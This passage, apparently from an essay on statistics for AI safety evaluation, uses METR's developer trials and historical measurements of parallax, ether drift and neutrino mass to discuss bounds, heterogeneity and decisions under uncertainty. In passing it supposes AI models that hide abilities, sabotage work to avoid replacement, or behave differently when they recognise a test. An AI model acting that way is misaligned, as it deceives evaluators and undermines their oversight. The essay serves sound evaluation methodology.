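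The same choice of prior affects how an evaluator should read a run of clean safety tests. If an evaluator starts with a 50% probability that a model never answers harmfully, and a flat prior for the rate otherwise, 1,000 clean runs raise the probability of "never" to 99.9%. If the evaluator instead uses a prior for the rate that is flat on a logarithmic scale from one in a million to 100%, the same 1,000 runs raise it only to 69%, and 100,000 clean runs only to 88%.

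Decisions rarely depend on whether an effect is exactly zero. Suppose that only effects above 0.03 would matter. In the first row of the table, the probability of such an effect is 44% before the tests and about 10% after they rule out everything above 0.1. This figure also depends on the prior, but the 0.03 threshold comes from the decision, so the analyst no longer has to argue about whether an effect of 0.01 is different from none.

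### METR's developer studies

The series discussed so far measured a fixed quantity. But AI systems change between measurements, and sometimes the test has to change too. METR's studies of software developers are a well-documented case.

The first study, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average. For nearly all of the tasks, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor Pro with the models Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers predicted that AI would shorten the tasks by 24%, and afterwards believed it had shortened them by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when developers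 could use AI.

The raw averages differ by even more, 34%. The tasks assigned to AI happened to be slightly harder, according to forecasts the developers made before the coin flip. Becker and colleagues correct for this by including the forecasts in the analysis, which also reduces the noise. They examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five, among them the developers' familiarity with their own code and the low reliability of the AI's suggestions. But they caution that the study was too small to test so many explanations separately.

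Earlier trials had found that AI speeds developers up. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google engineers the same complex task and estimated that AI reduced the time they spent on it by about 21%, with a wide confidence interval. The two results don't have to conflict, because an engineer with an assigned task has more to gain from AI than someone who already knows the project well.

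METR began a second study in August 2025 with newer tools. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first study. METR (2026) reports these changes in completion time when developers could use AI:

| Group | Change in time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First study, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second study, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
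| Second study, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Combining all three without regard to date (using logarithms, since the effects are ratios) would give an increase of 2%, with an interval from −7% to +12%. However, Q is 7.0 on 2 degrees of freedom, which chance alone would exceed only 3% of the time. The average mixes a probable slowdown with a probable speed-up and describes neither the early tools nor the later ones. A reader who saw only the average and its interval could mistake them for fairly precise evidence that AI makes no difference.

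The results for returning developers and for the first study differ by 2.3 standard errors (p = 0.02), assuming the two are independent. The change is therefore significant, although the later result on its own is not significantly different from zero. The results for the two later groups are similar enough to combine, which gives a reduction of about 6% (interval −16% to +5%). The blogger TFD also found 6% when analysing METR's data as a single sample (*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, 2026).

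METR does not believe the later figures measure the true speed-up, because the people and tasks in the study had changed along with the tools. A growing number of developers refused to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made taking part less attractive. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours by hand.

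A study can underestimate a speed-up if developers hold back tasks on which AI helps. Suppose all of a developer's tasks take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25% of the total time. If the developer holds back half of the tasks on which AI helps, only a third of the remaining tasks benefit, and the study finds a saving of 17%. If the developer holds back all of them, the study finds no saving. The coin flip doesn't correct this bias, because it only applies to tasks that the developer has already submitted.

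Some developers were also less likely to finish a task if the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the longest ones, the average time without AI would look too short, which would again hide a speed-up. Other problems have a less clear effect. Developers who ran AI agents often worked on something else while they waited, which made it hard for them to say how long a task had taken. Some also said that the quality of their code, or how much documentation and testing they added, differed between tasks with and without AI.

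METR concludes that the later figures are probably a lower bound on the speed-up, but only very weak evidence of its size. There are good reasons to think the figures are too low, but this is a judgement about the main biases, not a mathematical bound. TFD tried to gauge how large the bias might be. The estimated time saving was 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, 5% on the others, and 25% for the developer who seemed to gain most. TFD then estimated a saving of 20% by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled those with the largest gains. It deliberately chose assumptions that favour a large speed-up, and no analysis of the submitted tasks can show how much AI helps with the missing ones.

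A reader in early 2026 should therefore have moved from "AI probably slows experienced developers down on their own projects" to "AI probably speeds them up, by an unknown amount". The first study is still good evidence about early-2025 tools, although the true slowdown may have been smaller than 19%. The estimate was only 2.2 standard errors from zero, and many people heard about it because it was significant and surprising.

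Other methods have since produced much larger estimates. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR suspects that these answers are too high, and participants in the first trial had thought AI made them faster when it made them slower. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated that Claude Code made seven METR staff 1.5 to 13 times faster on the tasks they used it for. METR calls this a soft upper bound, because saving time on those tasks doesn't raise a person's total output by the same factor. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024 to calculate that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. Kwa assumes that the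 code is as good and as concise as before, and others at METR disagree with the calculation.

In November, METR published a review of Anthropic's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) on a benchmark index that the company uses. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but considers that share very uncertain. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the public report.

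These numbers should not go into the formula for combining estimates, because the time a developer needs for a task, the value of a person's work and the rate at which a company's models improve are different quantities. One can double while another barely changes. The later results make a substantial speed-up more plausible, but they can't narrow the interval from the trial.

### Published errors are usually too small

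All of these calculations assume that the stated standard errors are accurate. In the natural sciences, where researchers have measured many quantities repeatedly, stated errors have often turned out to be too small.

Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, compared historical measurements of physical constants with later, better values and found that the reported uncertainties consistently understated the actual errors. According to their figures, as given on the blog Overcoming Bias, 7% of 306 estimates of particle properties lay outside their 98% intervals, where only 2% should have. In seven other sets of measurements, the share outside ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%. The statistician Youden had earlier written, in *Systematic errors in physical constants*, that when two laboratories measured the same constant, their results almost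 always differed by a large multiple of their stated errors.

Bailey's study is much larger. He collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities, paired up the measurements of each quantity, and divided the difference in each pair by its combined standard error. He found far more large disagreements than there should be if the stated errors were right and followed a normal distribution:

| Type of measurement | Differ by more than 2 standard errors | By more than 5 | Limit that covers 95% of pairs |
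|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from a normal distribution | 4.6% | 0.00006% | 1.96 |
| Medical research | 18% | 2.0% | 3.5 |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% | 3.7 |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% | 4.0 |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% | 9.0 |

Results can disagree even when nobody has misjudged an error. Medical trials, for example, enrol different patients and define outcomes differently, so their true effects can differ. But in the comparisons between laboratories, all the participants measured the same thing, and their results disagreed most.

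If AI trials behave like medical ones, their results warrant similar caution. The change between METR's first study and its later result for returning developers was 2.3 standard errors. A normal distribution would produce a change that large by chance about 2% of the time, but under the curve Bailey fitted to the medical data, pairs of studies differ by that much about 14% of the time. The change is still more likely than not to be real, since better tools could plausibly have caused it, but the p-value of 0.02 overstates the evidence.

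Waiting for a better measurement also works less well in some fields. Bailey found that a new measurement in nuclear physics typically had half the uncertainty of the best earlier one. In medicine, it typically had about 1.6 times the uncertainty, because precision depends on the number of patients and each patient costs money. Trials with novices or developers also need many participants to be precise, and each one adds to the cost.

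Measurements of the same quantity can also agree for reasons other than accuracy. In physics, Bailey found that two measurements were more likely to agree if they were published close together. He attributes this to shared methods or to the influence of earlier results on what researchers expect. Robert Millikan's oil-drop measurement of the electron's charge was too low because he used a wrong value for the viscosity of air. The physicist Richard Feynman claimed that later values rose only gradually because researchers looked harder for mistakes when their result was far above Millikan's than when it was close.

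SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) collected the published values, which allows a check. These are some of them, in units of 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, compared with the modern value of 1.6022:

| Year and source | Method | Value and stated error | Distance from the modern value, in stated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1913, Millikan | Oil drops | 1.5920 ± 0.0030 | 3.4 below |
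| 1928, Wadlund | X-rays | 1.5924 ± 0.0023 | 4.3 below |
| 1929, Birge | Review | 1.5911 ± 0.0016 | 6.9 below |
| 1929, Bäcklin | X-rays | 1.5988 ± 0.0048 | 0.7 below |
| 1931, Bearden | X-rays | 1.6031 ± 0.0010 | 0.9 above |
| 1936, Bäcklin and Flemberg | Oil drops | 1.5850 ± 0.0027 | 6.4 below |
| 1936, Kellström | Oil drops | 1.6071 ± 0.0037 | 1.3 above |
| 1951, DuMond and Cohen | Review | 1.6019 ± 0.00002 | 14 below |

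The values stay near Millikan's until 1929 and then jump within two years, rather than creeping upwards, as physicists began to make full use of X-ray methods. DavePhD, a contributor to a website that checks popular claims, quotes a 1935 review that describes the same change. In 1929, physicists generally trusted Millikan's value to one part in 1,000. Six years later they had two competing values that differed by more than seven parts in 1,000, and they soon traced the difference to the viscosity of air.

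The record does fit a weaker version of Feynman's claim. APS Physics notes that Millikan's stated error was only 0.2%, and that nobody improved on his result for a decade. Wadlund's X-ray value, in the units of the time, matched Millikan's to all four digits. The X-ray method didn't depend on the viscosity of air, but its value was just as wrong. We can't tell from the published numbers whether Wadlund stopped looking for mistakes once the values agreed.

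Precision weighting would have made things worse in 1928. Combining Wadlund's value with the 1917 version of Millikan's, which had a stated error of 0.0032, gives 1.5923 ± 0.0019. This average is no closer to the truth than Wadlund's value, but its stated error is smaller, so it lies 5.3 stated errors from the modern value, compared with 4.3 for Wadlund's. An analyst would also have found no heterogeneity, because the two values were nearly identical.

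## What three long-unresolved measurements in astronomy and physics show

In three cases, researchers spent decades or centuries looking for an effect at the limit of their instruments without knowing whether it existed, whereas the physicists who measured the electron's charge disagreed only about its size. Astronomers eventually detected stellar parallax, the yearly shift in a star's position as Earth goes round the Sun. Ether drift, the expected effect of Earth's motion on the speed of light, turned out not to exist. The mass of the neutrino, an extremely light particle, is still too small for any laboratory to measure directly, but other evidence shows that it isn't zero.

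### Stellar parallax

If Earth moves round the Sun, nearby stars should appear to shift against more distant ones during the year, just as a nearby tree shifts against the hills when you step sideways. A star's parallax is half of its full yearly shift, and more distant stars have smaller parallaxes. Astronomers measure parallax in arcseconds. There are 60 arcseconds in an arcminute and 3,600 in a degree.

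In the late sixteenth century, the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe could measure positions to about one arcminute, and he saw no yearly shift in the stars. He took this as evidence that Earth stands still. Followers of Copernicus replied that the stars were too far away for the shift to be visible. Tycho could calculate that, for the full shift to stay below one arcminute, the stars had to be about 700 times as far away as Saturn, with nothing in between. Even stars of medium brightness would then have to be wider than Earth's orbit, because they looked about one arcminute wide to the naked eye but would shift by less than that when seen from opposite sides of the orbit.

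The null result ruled out only the combination of a moving Earth and fairly close stars. Tycho rejected the Earth's motion, but the stars were in fact much farther away than he assumed. Alpha Centauri, the nearest bright star, is about 29,000 times as far away as Saturn, and its full yearly shift is 1.5 arcseconds, a fortieth of Tycho's limit. The apparent widths of the stars came from blurring in the eye and the air.

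The main claims and bounds before 1841 were these, in arcseconds:

| Observer | Star | Result | Instrument's precision or stated error | Modern parallax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tycho, 1580s | Many | No shift seen | About 60 | 0.74 or less |
| Hooke, 1669 | Gamma Draconis | Nearly 30 | Not stated | 0.02 |
| Flamsteed, 1690s | Polaris | About 40 | About 10 | 0.008 |
| Bradley, 1728 | Gamma Draconis | Below 1 | About 1 | 0.02 |
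| Brinkley, from 1810 | Vega and others | 1 to 3 | About 1 | 0.13 (Vega) |
| Struve, 1837 | Vega | 0.125 | 0.055 | 0.130 |
| Bessel, 1838 | 61 Cygni | 0.314 | 0.020 | 0.286 |
| Henderson, 1839 | Alpha Centauri | 1.16 | 0.11 | 0.742 |
| Struve, 1840 | Vega | 0.261 | 0.025 | 0.130 |

Robert Hooke based his claim on only four observations. To check it, Samuel Molyneux and James Bradley began observing the same star in December 1725 with a telescope fixed to a chimney. The star moved by about 39 arcseconds over the year, but it was furthest south in March, not in December as parallax would have caused.

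Bradley found the explanation in 1728. Someone walking through vertically falling rain has to tilt the umbrella forward, and an astronomer on a moving Earth has to tilt the telescope in the direction of travel. The angle is Earth's speed divided by the speed of light, or 30/300,000 radians, which is about 20 arcseconds each way. This effect, called aberration, also accounts for the 40 arcseconds that John Flamsteed had mistaken for parallax. After subtracting it, Bradley could say that the star's parallax was below one arcsecond. Aberration was direct evidence that Earth moves, so astronomers had settled Tycho's question a century before anyone measured a parallax.

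From 1810, John Brinkley in Dublin reported parallaxes of one to three arcseconds for Vega and several other bright stars. John Pond, the Astronomer Royal at Greenwich, found none. They argued for more than a decade because both were working at the limit of their instruments and neither could show what was wrong with the other's. Pond was right that Brinkley's reported parallaxes were errors, but his failure to detect any did not prove that the true parallaxes were zero. According to *The History of Astrometry* (2012), the long record of false claims left astronomers sceptical when Wilhelm Struve announced a parallax for Vega in 1837.

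Friedrich Bessel's measurements of 61 Cygni persuaded astronomers that he had detected its parallax. He chose this faint star because it moves unusually fast across the sky, which suggested that it was close. He measured its angular distance from each of two background stars about 100 times over a year, and his parallax estimate was 16 times its stated error. In *The First Stellar Parallaxes Revisited*, Reid and Menten (2020) repeated his calculations on the original data and got almost the same numbers. They also found a systematic error. The two background stars gave parallaxes of 0.369 and 0.260 arcseconds, which differ by 2.7 standard errors, and the measurements from the second star were too low in cold months and too high in warm ones. A larger temperature correction brings the combined value to the modern value of 0.286, but Reid and Menten chose the correction's size to give that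 answer, so the agreement isn't independent evidence. The parallax was large enough for Bessel to detect despite the error.

Struve's first value for Vega's parallax was almost exactly right, and his second, based on far more data, was twice the true value. He had measured Vega's position relative to a background star in two directions. According to Reid and Menten, one direction in the early data gives a parallax of 0.252 and the other a physically impossible −0.225, and their weighted average happens to fall near the true value. By 1840 Struve had stopped using the second direction because he thought its measurements were less accurate. Reid and Menten found them about as precise as the others and suspect that he distrusted them because they showed no clear parallax. The direction he kept also had a seasonal error, probably from temperature, that made the parallax look larger.

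Struve's second value differs from the true value by five times his stated error. Reid and Menten conclude that he underestimated his errors, because they had to raise his error for a single position from 0.155 to 0.228 to match the scatter in the early data. But Struve called the 0.155 a "probable error", which conventionally means that half of all measurements have a larger error. A probable error of 0.155 equals a standard error of 0.230, so his early estimate may have been accurate, and a modern reader who takes it for a standard error would be too confident. If his stated error of 0.025 for the second value was also a probable error, that value is 3.5 standard errors from the true one, still too far to attribute to chance.

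Thomas Henderson's value for Alpha Centauri was also too high, by nearly four times its stated error, going by the figures in *Astrometric accuracy during the past 2000 years* (2017). So two of the three astronomers who first detected parallax got its size badly wrong.

### Ether drift

Nineteenth-century physicists thought that light travelled through a medium, the ether, as sound travels through air. Since Earth moves round the Sun at 30 km/s, they expected light to take slightly different times to travel along Earth's direction of motion and across it.

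Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tested this in 1887. They split a beam of light, sent the halves back and forth along two perpendicular paths of length L, and recombined them to produce a pattern of bright and dark bands called fringes. If the ether flows past at speed v, the round trip along the flow takes

L/(c − v) + L/(c + v) ≈ (2L/c)(1 + v²/c²)

while the trip across it takes about (2L/c)(1 + v²/2c²), where c is the speed of light. Turning the apparatus by 90 degrees swaps the two paths, which should move the pattern by

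shift in fringes = 2L/λ × v²/c²

where λ is the wavelength of the light. With L = 11 metres, a wavelength of 0.55 thousandths of a millimetre and v²/c² equal to one in 100 million, the expected shift was 0.4 fringes. Michelson and Morley saw less than a twentieth of that.

| Experiment | Expected shift, in fringes | Observed | Speed through the ether |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michelson, 1881 | 0.04 | Below 0.02 | Below 21 km/s |
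| Michelson and Morley, 1887 | 0.4 | Below 0.02 | Below 7.5 km/s |
| Miller, 1925–26 | 1.1 | 0.09 | About 8 km/s |
| Joos, 1930 | 0.75 | Below 0.002 | Below 1.5 km/s |

The shift depends on the square of the speed, so a hundredfold reduction in the shift lowers the bound on the speed only tenfold.

Michelson and Morley had observed for only a few days in July, when the Sun's motion might have cancelled Earth's. Dayton Miller removed that objection by observing in different seasons on Mount Wilson, and he also used a longer light path. He found a small shift that varied with the instrument's direction, as an ether drift should. It was about a twelfth of the expected size, but he interpreted it as a motion of about 200 km/s through an ether that Earth partly drags along. Georg Joos then found no shift with an instrument that could have detected one about a fortieth the size of Miller's.

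In 1955, Robert Shankland and colleagues re-examined Miller's records and blamed temperature differences in his building. Roberts, in *An Explanation of Dayton Miller's Anomalous "Ether Drift" Result*, objects that they showed only a loose correlation with temperature and didn't explain why it would look so much like an ether drift. Roberts's own explanation concerns the way Miller processed his readings:

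1. Miller read the position of the fringes at 16 points on each turn of the instrument, for 20 turns. In one typical run, the pattern drifted by about 6 fringes, 100 times the size of the final signal.
2. He averaged the 20 turns and subtracted a straight line to remove the drift.
3. An ether signal repeats every half turn, so he also averaged the two halves of the turn.

These steps preserve an ether signal, but they also remove every variation slower than a half turn. A drifting instrument varies most at slow rates, so the largest remaining variation is the one that repeats every half turn. Drift alone would therefore usually produce the pattern Miller was looking for. Roberts also calculates an error of 0.7 to 0.8 fringes for points on a curve whose height was 0.06. Averaging 40 readings would have reduced a random error more than sixfold, but the drift moved successive readings in the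 same direction.

*The classical ether-drift experiments* (2013) disputes part of this. Roberts had shown that the drift was not a straight line by comparing readings half a turn apart, which an ether signal would affect equally. The 2013 paper argues that instruments also have errors that repeat once per full turn, which would make those readings differ even if the drift were straight, and that Shankland's team had found a straight line to be a good approximation. This weakens one of Roberts's tests but doesn't show that the remaining signal is an ether drift.

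Roberts then modelled the drift in 67 runs and left out 14 in which the instrument was very unstable. In the other 53, the model reproduced the readings exactly, leaving no signal and an upper bound of 6 km/s. This exact match is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Miller's readings and the model both changed in steps of 0.1 fringes, larger than the 0.06 fringes in question.

The best evidence against Miller therefore comes from other instruments. Modern experiments compare the frequencies of two lasers, each tuned to the length of its own optical cavity, as the cavities rotate. Under the ether theory of 1887, the rotation would change the relative frequency by about 5 parts in a billion. In 2009, two such experiments found no change at a level of about one part in 10¹⁷, which corresponds to a speed through the ether of about 1.3 metres per second, or walking pace.

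### Neutrino mass

When tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, decays, it emits an electron and a neutrino that share about 18,600 electronvolts (eV) of energy. If the neutrino has mass, some energy always goes into that mass, so the fastest electrons have slightly less energy than they otherwise would. Physicists look for this shortfall at the top of the energy range, where electrons are scarce. In KATRIN, the German experiment that holds the current record, fewer than one electron per second arrives within 10 eV of the maximum.

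These experiments estimate the square of the neutrino's mass. The square of a real mass can't be negative, but the estimate can be if the detector happens to record more fast electrons than expected for a massless neutrino. When the true value is zero, about half of all estimates should be negative (Parno, 2026, *Overview of Neutrino-Mass Determination*).

| Experiment | Squared mass (standard error), in eV² | Upper bound on the mass, in eV |
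|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, 1991 | −147 (79) | 9.3 |
| Tokyo, 1991 | −65 (107) | 13 |
| Zurich, 1992 | −24 (78) | 11 |
| Mainz, 1993 | −39 (37) | 7.2 |
| Livermore, 1995 | −130 (25) | 7.0 |
| Mainz, 2005 | −0.6 (3.0) | 2.3 |
| KATRIN, first campaign | −1.0 (1.0) | 1.1 |
| KATRIN, second campaign | 0.26 (0.34) | 0.9 |
| KATRIN, first five campaigns | −0.14 (0.14) | 0.45 |

The bounds are at 95% confidence for the older experiments and 90% for KATRIN. *First direct neutrino-mass measurement with sub-eV sensitivity* (2021) reports the second KATRIN campaign. The last row comes from *Direct neutrino-mass measurement based on 259 days of KATRIN data* (Aker, Batzler and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science* in 2025.

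All five estimates from the 1990s are negative, and Livermore's is five standard errors below zero, which chance can't explain. The likely cause was a systematic error in the assumed energies. If analysts overlook extra spread in the electrons' energies, with standard deviation σ, the estimated squared mass falls by about 2σ². An overlooked spread of 8 eV, less than 0.05% of the electrons' energy, is enough to produce an estimate of −130. At Mainz, physicists traced the problem to the film of frozen tritium, which roughened as it warmed, and solved it by keeping the film colder. For Los Alamos and Livermore, better calculations of the molecules left behind by the decay later removed the negative values.

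Because the sign was impossible, everyone knew that something was wrong. An error in the other direction is much harder to notice. In 1980, a group in Moscow had announced a mass of around 30 eV, which the experiments of the 1990s ruled out.

### Bounds near a physical limit

A negative estimate of a quantity that can't be negative is awkward to turn into an upper bound. For a normally distributed measurement, the ordinary 90% upper bound is the estimate plus 1.28 standard errors. If the estimate is 1.8 standard errors below zero, the bound is also below zero, so the interval contains no possible value.

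*A Unified Approach to the Classical Statistical Analysis of Small Signals* (Feldman and Cousins, 1998) solved this problem and a less obvious one. Many physicists would report an upper bound if the result was small and a two-sided interval if it was large, which Feldman and Cousins call "flip-flopping". Each kind of interval is correct by itself, but choosing between them after seeing the data can make the stated confidence level wrong. In their example, where the switch happens at three standard errors, the supposed 90% intervals contain the true value only 85% of the time over a wide range of true values. An AI evaluator who reports an upper bound when a model seems safe and an interval when it doesn't makes the same mistake.

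Their method decides in advance which results count as compatible with each possible true value. For a given true value, it ranks every possible result by the ratio

R = probability of the result if this value is true / probability of the result under the best-fitting value that is physically possible

It accepts results in order of this ratio until they add up to 90% probability. The confidence interval then consists of all true values for which the observed result is among the accepted ones. In units of the standard error, this gives:

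| Estimate | Ordinary 90% upper bound | Feldman–Cousins 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.72 | 0 to 0.40 |
| −1 | 0.28 | 0 to 0.81 |
| 0 | 1.28 | 0 to 1.64 |
| 1 | 2.28 | 0 to 2.64 |
| 2 | 3.28 | 0.58 to 3.64 |

The interval is never empty, and it changes from an upper bound to a two-sided interval without any decision by the analyst.

The method also works for counts with a known background, such as a grader's false flags. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 1% of clean transcripts, never misses a harmful one, and reads 350 transcripts. It should raise about 3.5 false flags, but it raises only 2 flags in total. The 90% upper bound from Feldman and Cousins is 2.7 harmful transcripts, or 0.8% of the 350.

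A worse test can still produce a tighter bound than a better one. If this grader, which should raise 3.5 false flags on average, flags nothing, the bound is 1.06 transcripts. If a perfect grader with no false flags also flags nothing, the bound is 2.44. The worse grader gets the tighter bound only because it happened to raise fewer false flags than expected. Feldman and Cousins therefore recommend that, when a count is below the expected background, researchers also publish the average bound the experiment would give if there were no signal. For this grader, that average is 4.6 transcripts, or 1.3%. Readers who see a bound of 0.8% beside that 1.3% can tell that it is partly due to luck.

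Aker and colleagues, the KATRIN physicists, got an estimate about one standard error below zero. Feldman and Cousins's method would have given an upper bound of 0.31 eV. The KATRIN team instead used a method that reports the experiment's expected bound whenever the estimate is negative, and published a bound of 0.45 eV.

They also guarded against the kind of choice that misled Struve. Two teams analysed the data separately, at first using a model in which someone had changed the spread of the molecules' energies by an amount hidden from them. A wrong spread shifts the squared mass, as it had in the 1990s, so nobody could tell which choices would move the result towards a preferred value. After revealing the result, they found that they had combined one campaign's data incorrectly. They reviewed every input and repeated the analysis. The estimate changed only slightly, and the systematic error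 increased.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Physicists know that neutrinos have mass because the three types turn into one another as they travel. In the simplest case, with two types, the probability of a change is

P = sin²(2θ) × sin²(1.27 × Δm² × L/E)

where θ describes how the types mix, L is the distance in kilometres, E is the energy in billions of electronvolts and Δm² is the difference between two squared masses. If every mass were zero, Δm² would be zero and no neutrino would ever change type. Experiments around the turn of the century showed that they do, so at least one mass is not zero.

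The differences also imply that the mass KATRIN measures is at least about 0.009 eV or 0.05 eV, depending on which neutrinos are heaviest. China's JUNO detector is meant to determine which are heaviest, according to Xinhua's *China's JUNO team releases first physics result about neutrino in Nature* (2026). KATRIN's present upper bound allows a squared mass about 2,600 times the square of the lower minimum.

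More data will not close that gap. The KATRIN team expected to have recorded more than 220 million electrons by the end of 2025, according to SciTechDaily's *Physicists Tighten the Net Around the Elusive Sterile Neutrino*. The published bound is based on 36 million. The larger sample would cut the random error in the squared mass from 0.108 to 0.044 eV², but if the systematic error stayed at 0.072 eV², the bound would fall only to about 0.36 eV. To reach their target of 0.3 eV, the physicists also have to halve the systematic error.

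Cosmologists can estimate the sum of the three neutrino masses from how galaxies cluster, but the answer depends on their model of the universe. Parno cites an upper bound of 0.064 eV under the standard model of cosmology, barely above the minimum of about 0.06 eV, and notes that a negative sum seems to fit the data best. The news report *我科研团队获得中微子总质量约0.1电子伏特的新线索* (杨, 2026) describes a Chinese team that found a sum of 0.098 eV, 2.7 standard errors from zero, after letting the strength of dark energy change over time and the effective number of neutrino types vary. With constant dark energy, the same data mainly gave an upper bound. The 0.098 eV result is weaker evidence than 2.7 standard errors would normally be, because the team compared several models.

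### What distinguished the real effects

| Question | Parallax | Ether drift | Neutrino mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the result shrink as instruments improved? | Yes, until 1838 | Yes, apart from Miller's | Yes, so far |
| Did theory fix the expected size? | No | Yes | No, but there is now a minimum |
| Did the signal have a distinctive pattern? | Yes, but temperature also varies yearly | Yes, but Miller's processing gave drift the same pattern | Yes, but misjudged energies distort it |
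| Did an independent method settle the matter? | Yes, for Earth's motion | Instruments of other designs did | Yes, for existence but not size |

In all three cases, the results shrank as the instruments improved, whether or not the effect was real. Changes after detection are more informative. Since 1838, the error in the parallax of 61 Cygni has fallen more than 300-fold, from 0.020 to 0.00006 arcseconds, while the estimate has moved only from 0.314 to 0.286 arcseconds. None of the false effects in these histories stayed that close to its original size as measurements improved.

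How much a null result could show depended most on the expected size of the effect. The ether theory predicted a shift of 0.4 fringes, so a result below 0.02 was strong evidence against it. The theory that the Earth moves predicted a parallax but not its size, because nobody knew how far away the stars were. Once Miller allowed the ether to be dragged along by an unknown amount, almost any small shift was compatible with his theory. Similarly, an evaluator who suspects that a model is hiding an ability can explain each failure to find it as better hiding, unless they have stated in advance how often the ability should appear.

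A distinctive pattern helped only when researchers checked whether noise could also produce it. Bradley ruled out parallax because the star's movement came three months late. Miller found the pattern he expected but had no way to see that drift would produce it too. Evaluators can look for conditions that would change a real effect but not the error. For instance, if a model sabotages work to avoid being replaced, removing the threat should lower the rate of sabotage, while a grader's false flags should stay about the same as long as the transcripts are otherwise similar.

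Repeating the same kind of measurement did not settle any of the three disputes. Aberration showed that Earth moves, and the discovery that neutrinos change type showed that they have mass, although researchers still could not detect stellar parallax or measure neutrino mass directly. For ether drift, the decisive evidence came from instruments with different sources of error. Special relativity, which predicts no drift, also passed many unrelated tests.

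### Langmuir's marks of "pathological science"

In a talk in 1953, the American chemist Irving Langmuir described cases in which competent scientists had fooled themselves. His main example, N-rays, was a supposed form of radiation that only some observers could see. Langmuir's talk survives as a transcript, *Colloquium on Pathological Science* (1953), and *Physics Today* later printed it as *Pathological Science* (Langmuir and Hall, 1989). Berkeley Lab's *Pathological Science* summarises his list of symptoms. There are six in all:

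1. A barely detectable cause produces the effect, and a stronger cause doesn't make the effect larger.
2. The effect stays close to the limit of detection, or takes very many measurements to establish.
3. Its supporters claim great accuracy.
4. They propose fantastic theories that contradict experience.
5. They answer criticism with excuses invented on the spot.
6. The share of supporters rises to about half and then gradually falls away.

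Most of these symptoms fit the real effects as well as the false one. All three quantities spent decades near the limit of detection. Struve overstated the accuracy of his measurement of a real parallax. In Tycho's time, a moving Earth surrounded by unimaginably distant stars was a fantastic theory that contradicted experience, and saying the stars were too far away to show a parallax looked like an excuse. That explanation was correct, but Miller's explanation of his small shift was wrong. The sixth symptom is visible only after a dispute ends, so it can't help anyone judge a claim that is still disputed.

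The first symptom is more useful because researchers can test it. A longer light path should produce a larger ether shift, but Joos found less than a fortieth of Miller's shift with a path about two thirds as long. Parallax measurements passed a similar test. Bessel expected 61 Cygni to have a large parallax because it moves quickly across the sky, and its parallax is more than twice that of Vega, a much brighter star. Researchers can't apply the test to neutrinos because they can't change a neutrino's mass.

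Rousseau, a physical chemist at Bell Laboratories, condensed Langmuir's list to two characteristics and added a third that he considered the most important, a reluctance to run experiments that could disprove the effect. This describes bad research practice well, but it would not have exposed Miller's error, since he spent years on his measurements and tested the influence of heat.

A reader who strictly applied the list of symptoms would have rejected stellar parallax in 1837. The symptoms are reasons to ask for a better experiment, but they don't show that an effect is absent. Likewise, an AI capability that appears in 1% of runs shouldn't be considered less credible just because a 1% rate is hard to measure.

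### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

These three famous cases were chosen because they illustrate different outcomes, so we can't infer from the two real effects that two thirds of all borderline effects are real. Historians also write much more about disputes that ended in a discovery or changed a theory than about small anomalies that disappeared when someone repaired an instrument, so even a longer list of well-known cases would give a misleading proportion.

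The quantities in these cases also stayed the same while the instruments improved. Vega's parallax has barely changed since Brinkley measured it, so a modern measurement can show that he was wrong. But if evaluators find no dangerous capability in one model and clear signs of it in its successor two years later, they can't tell from those results whether the first test missed it or the capability is new. They would have to run the improved test on the old model, which is possible only if the developer has kept it and still allows access.

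Unlike stars, AI models may also behave differently when they are observed. More precise instruments eventually revealed parallax, but a longer and more carefully controlled evaluation may be easier for a model to recognise as a test. The random error would then shrink while the systematic error grew.

Evaluators have one advantage over the astronomers because they can use positive controls. Bessel couldn't move a star by 0.3 arcseconds to check whether his telescope would detect the shift. KATRIN's physicists can come closer to such a check by sending electrons of known energy through their apparatus.

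## Deciding and reporting while the estimate is unresolved

An AI developer often has only weeks to decide whether to release a model and with which safeguards. If evaluations haven't shown by then whether the model is dangerous, the decision depends on what the developer does by default when there is no proof.

### Two rules for the same evidence

A developer can add a safeguard once the evidence shows a danger, which means the lower end of the confidence interval is above the level of danger that matters. Alternatively, the developer can keep the safeguard until the evidence rules the danger out, which means the upper end is below that level.

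Suppose a developer would restrict a model that raises novices' success at a dangerous task by 5 percentage points or more. Three possible trial results, with one-sided 95% bounds, lead to these decisions:

| Estimated increase (standard error) | Lower bound | Upper bound | Restrict if danger is shown? | Restrict until danger is ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
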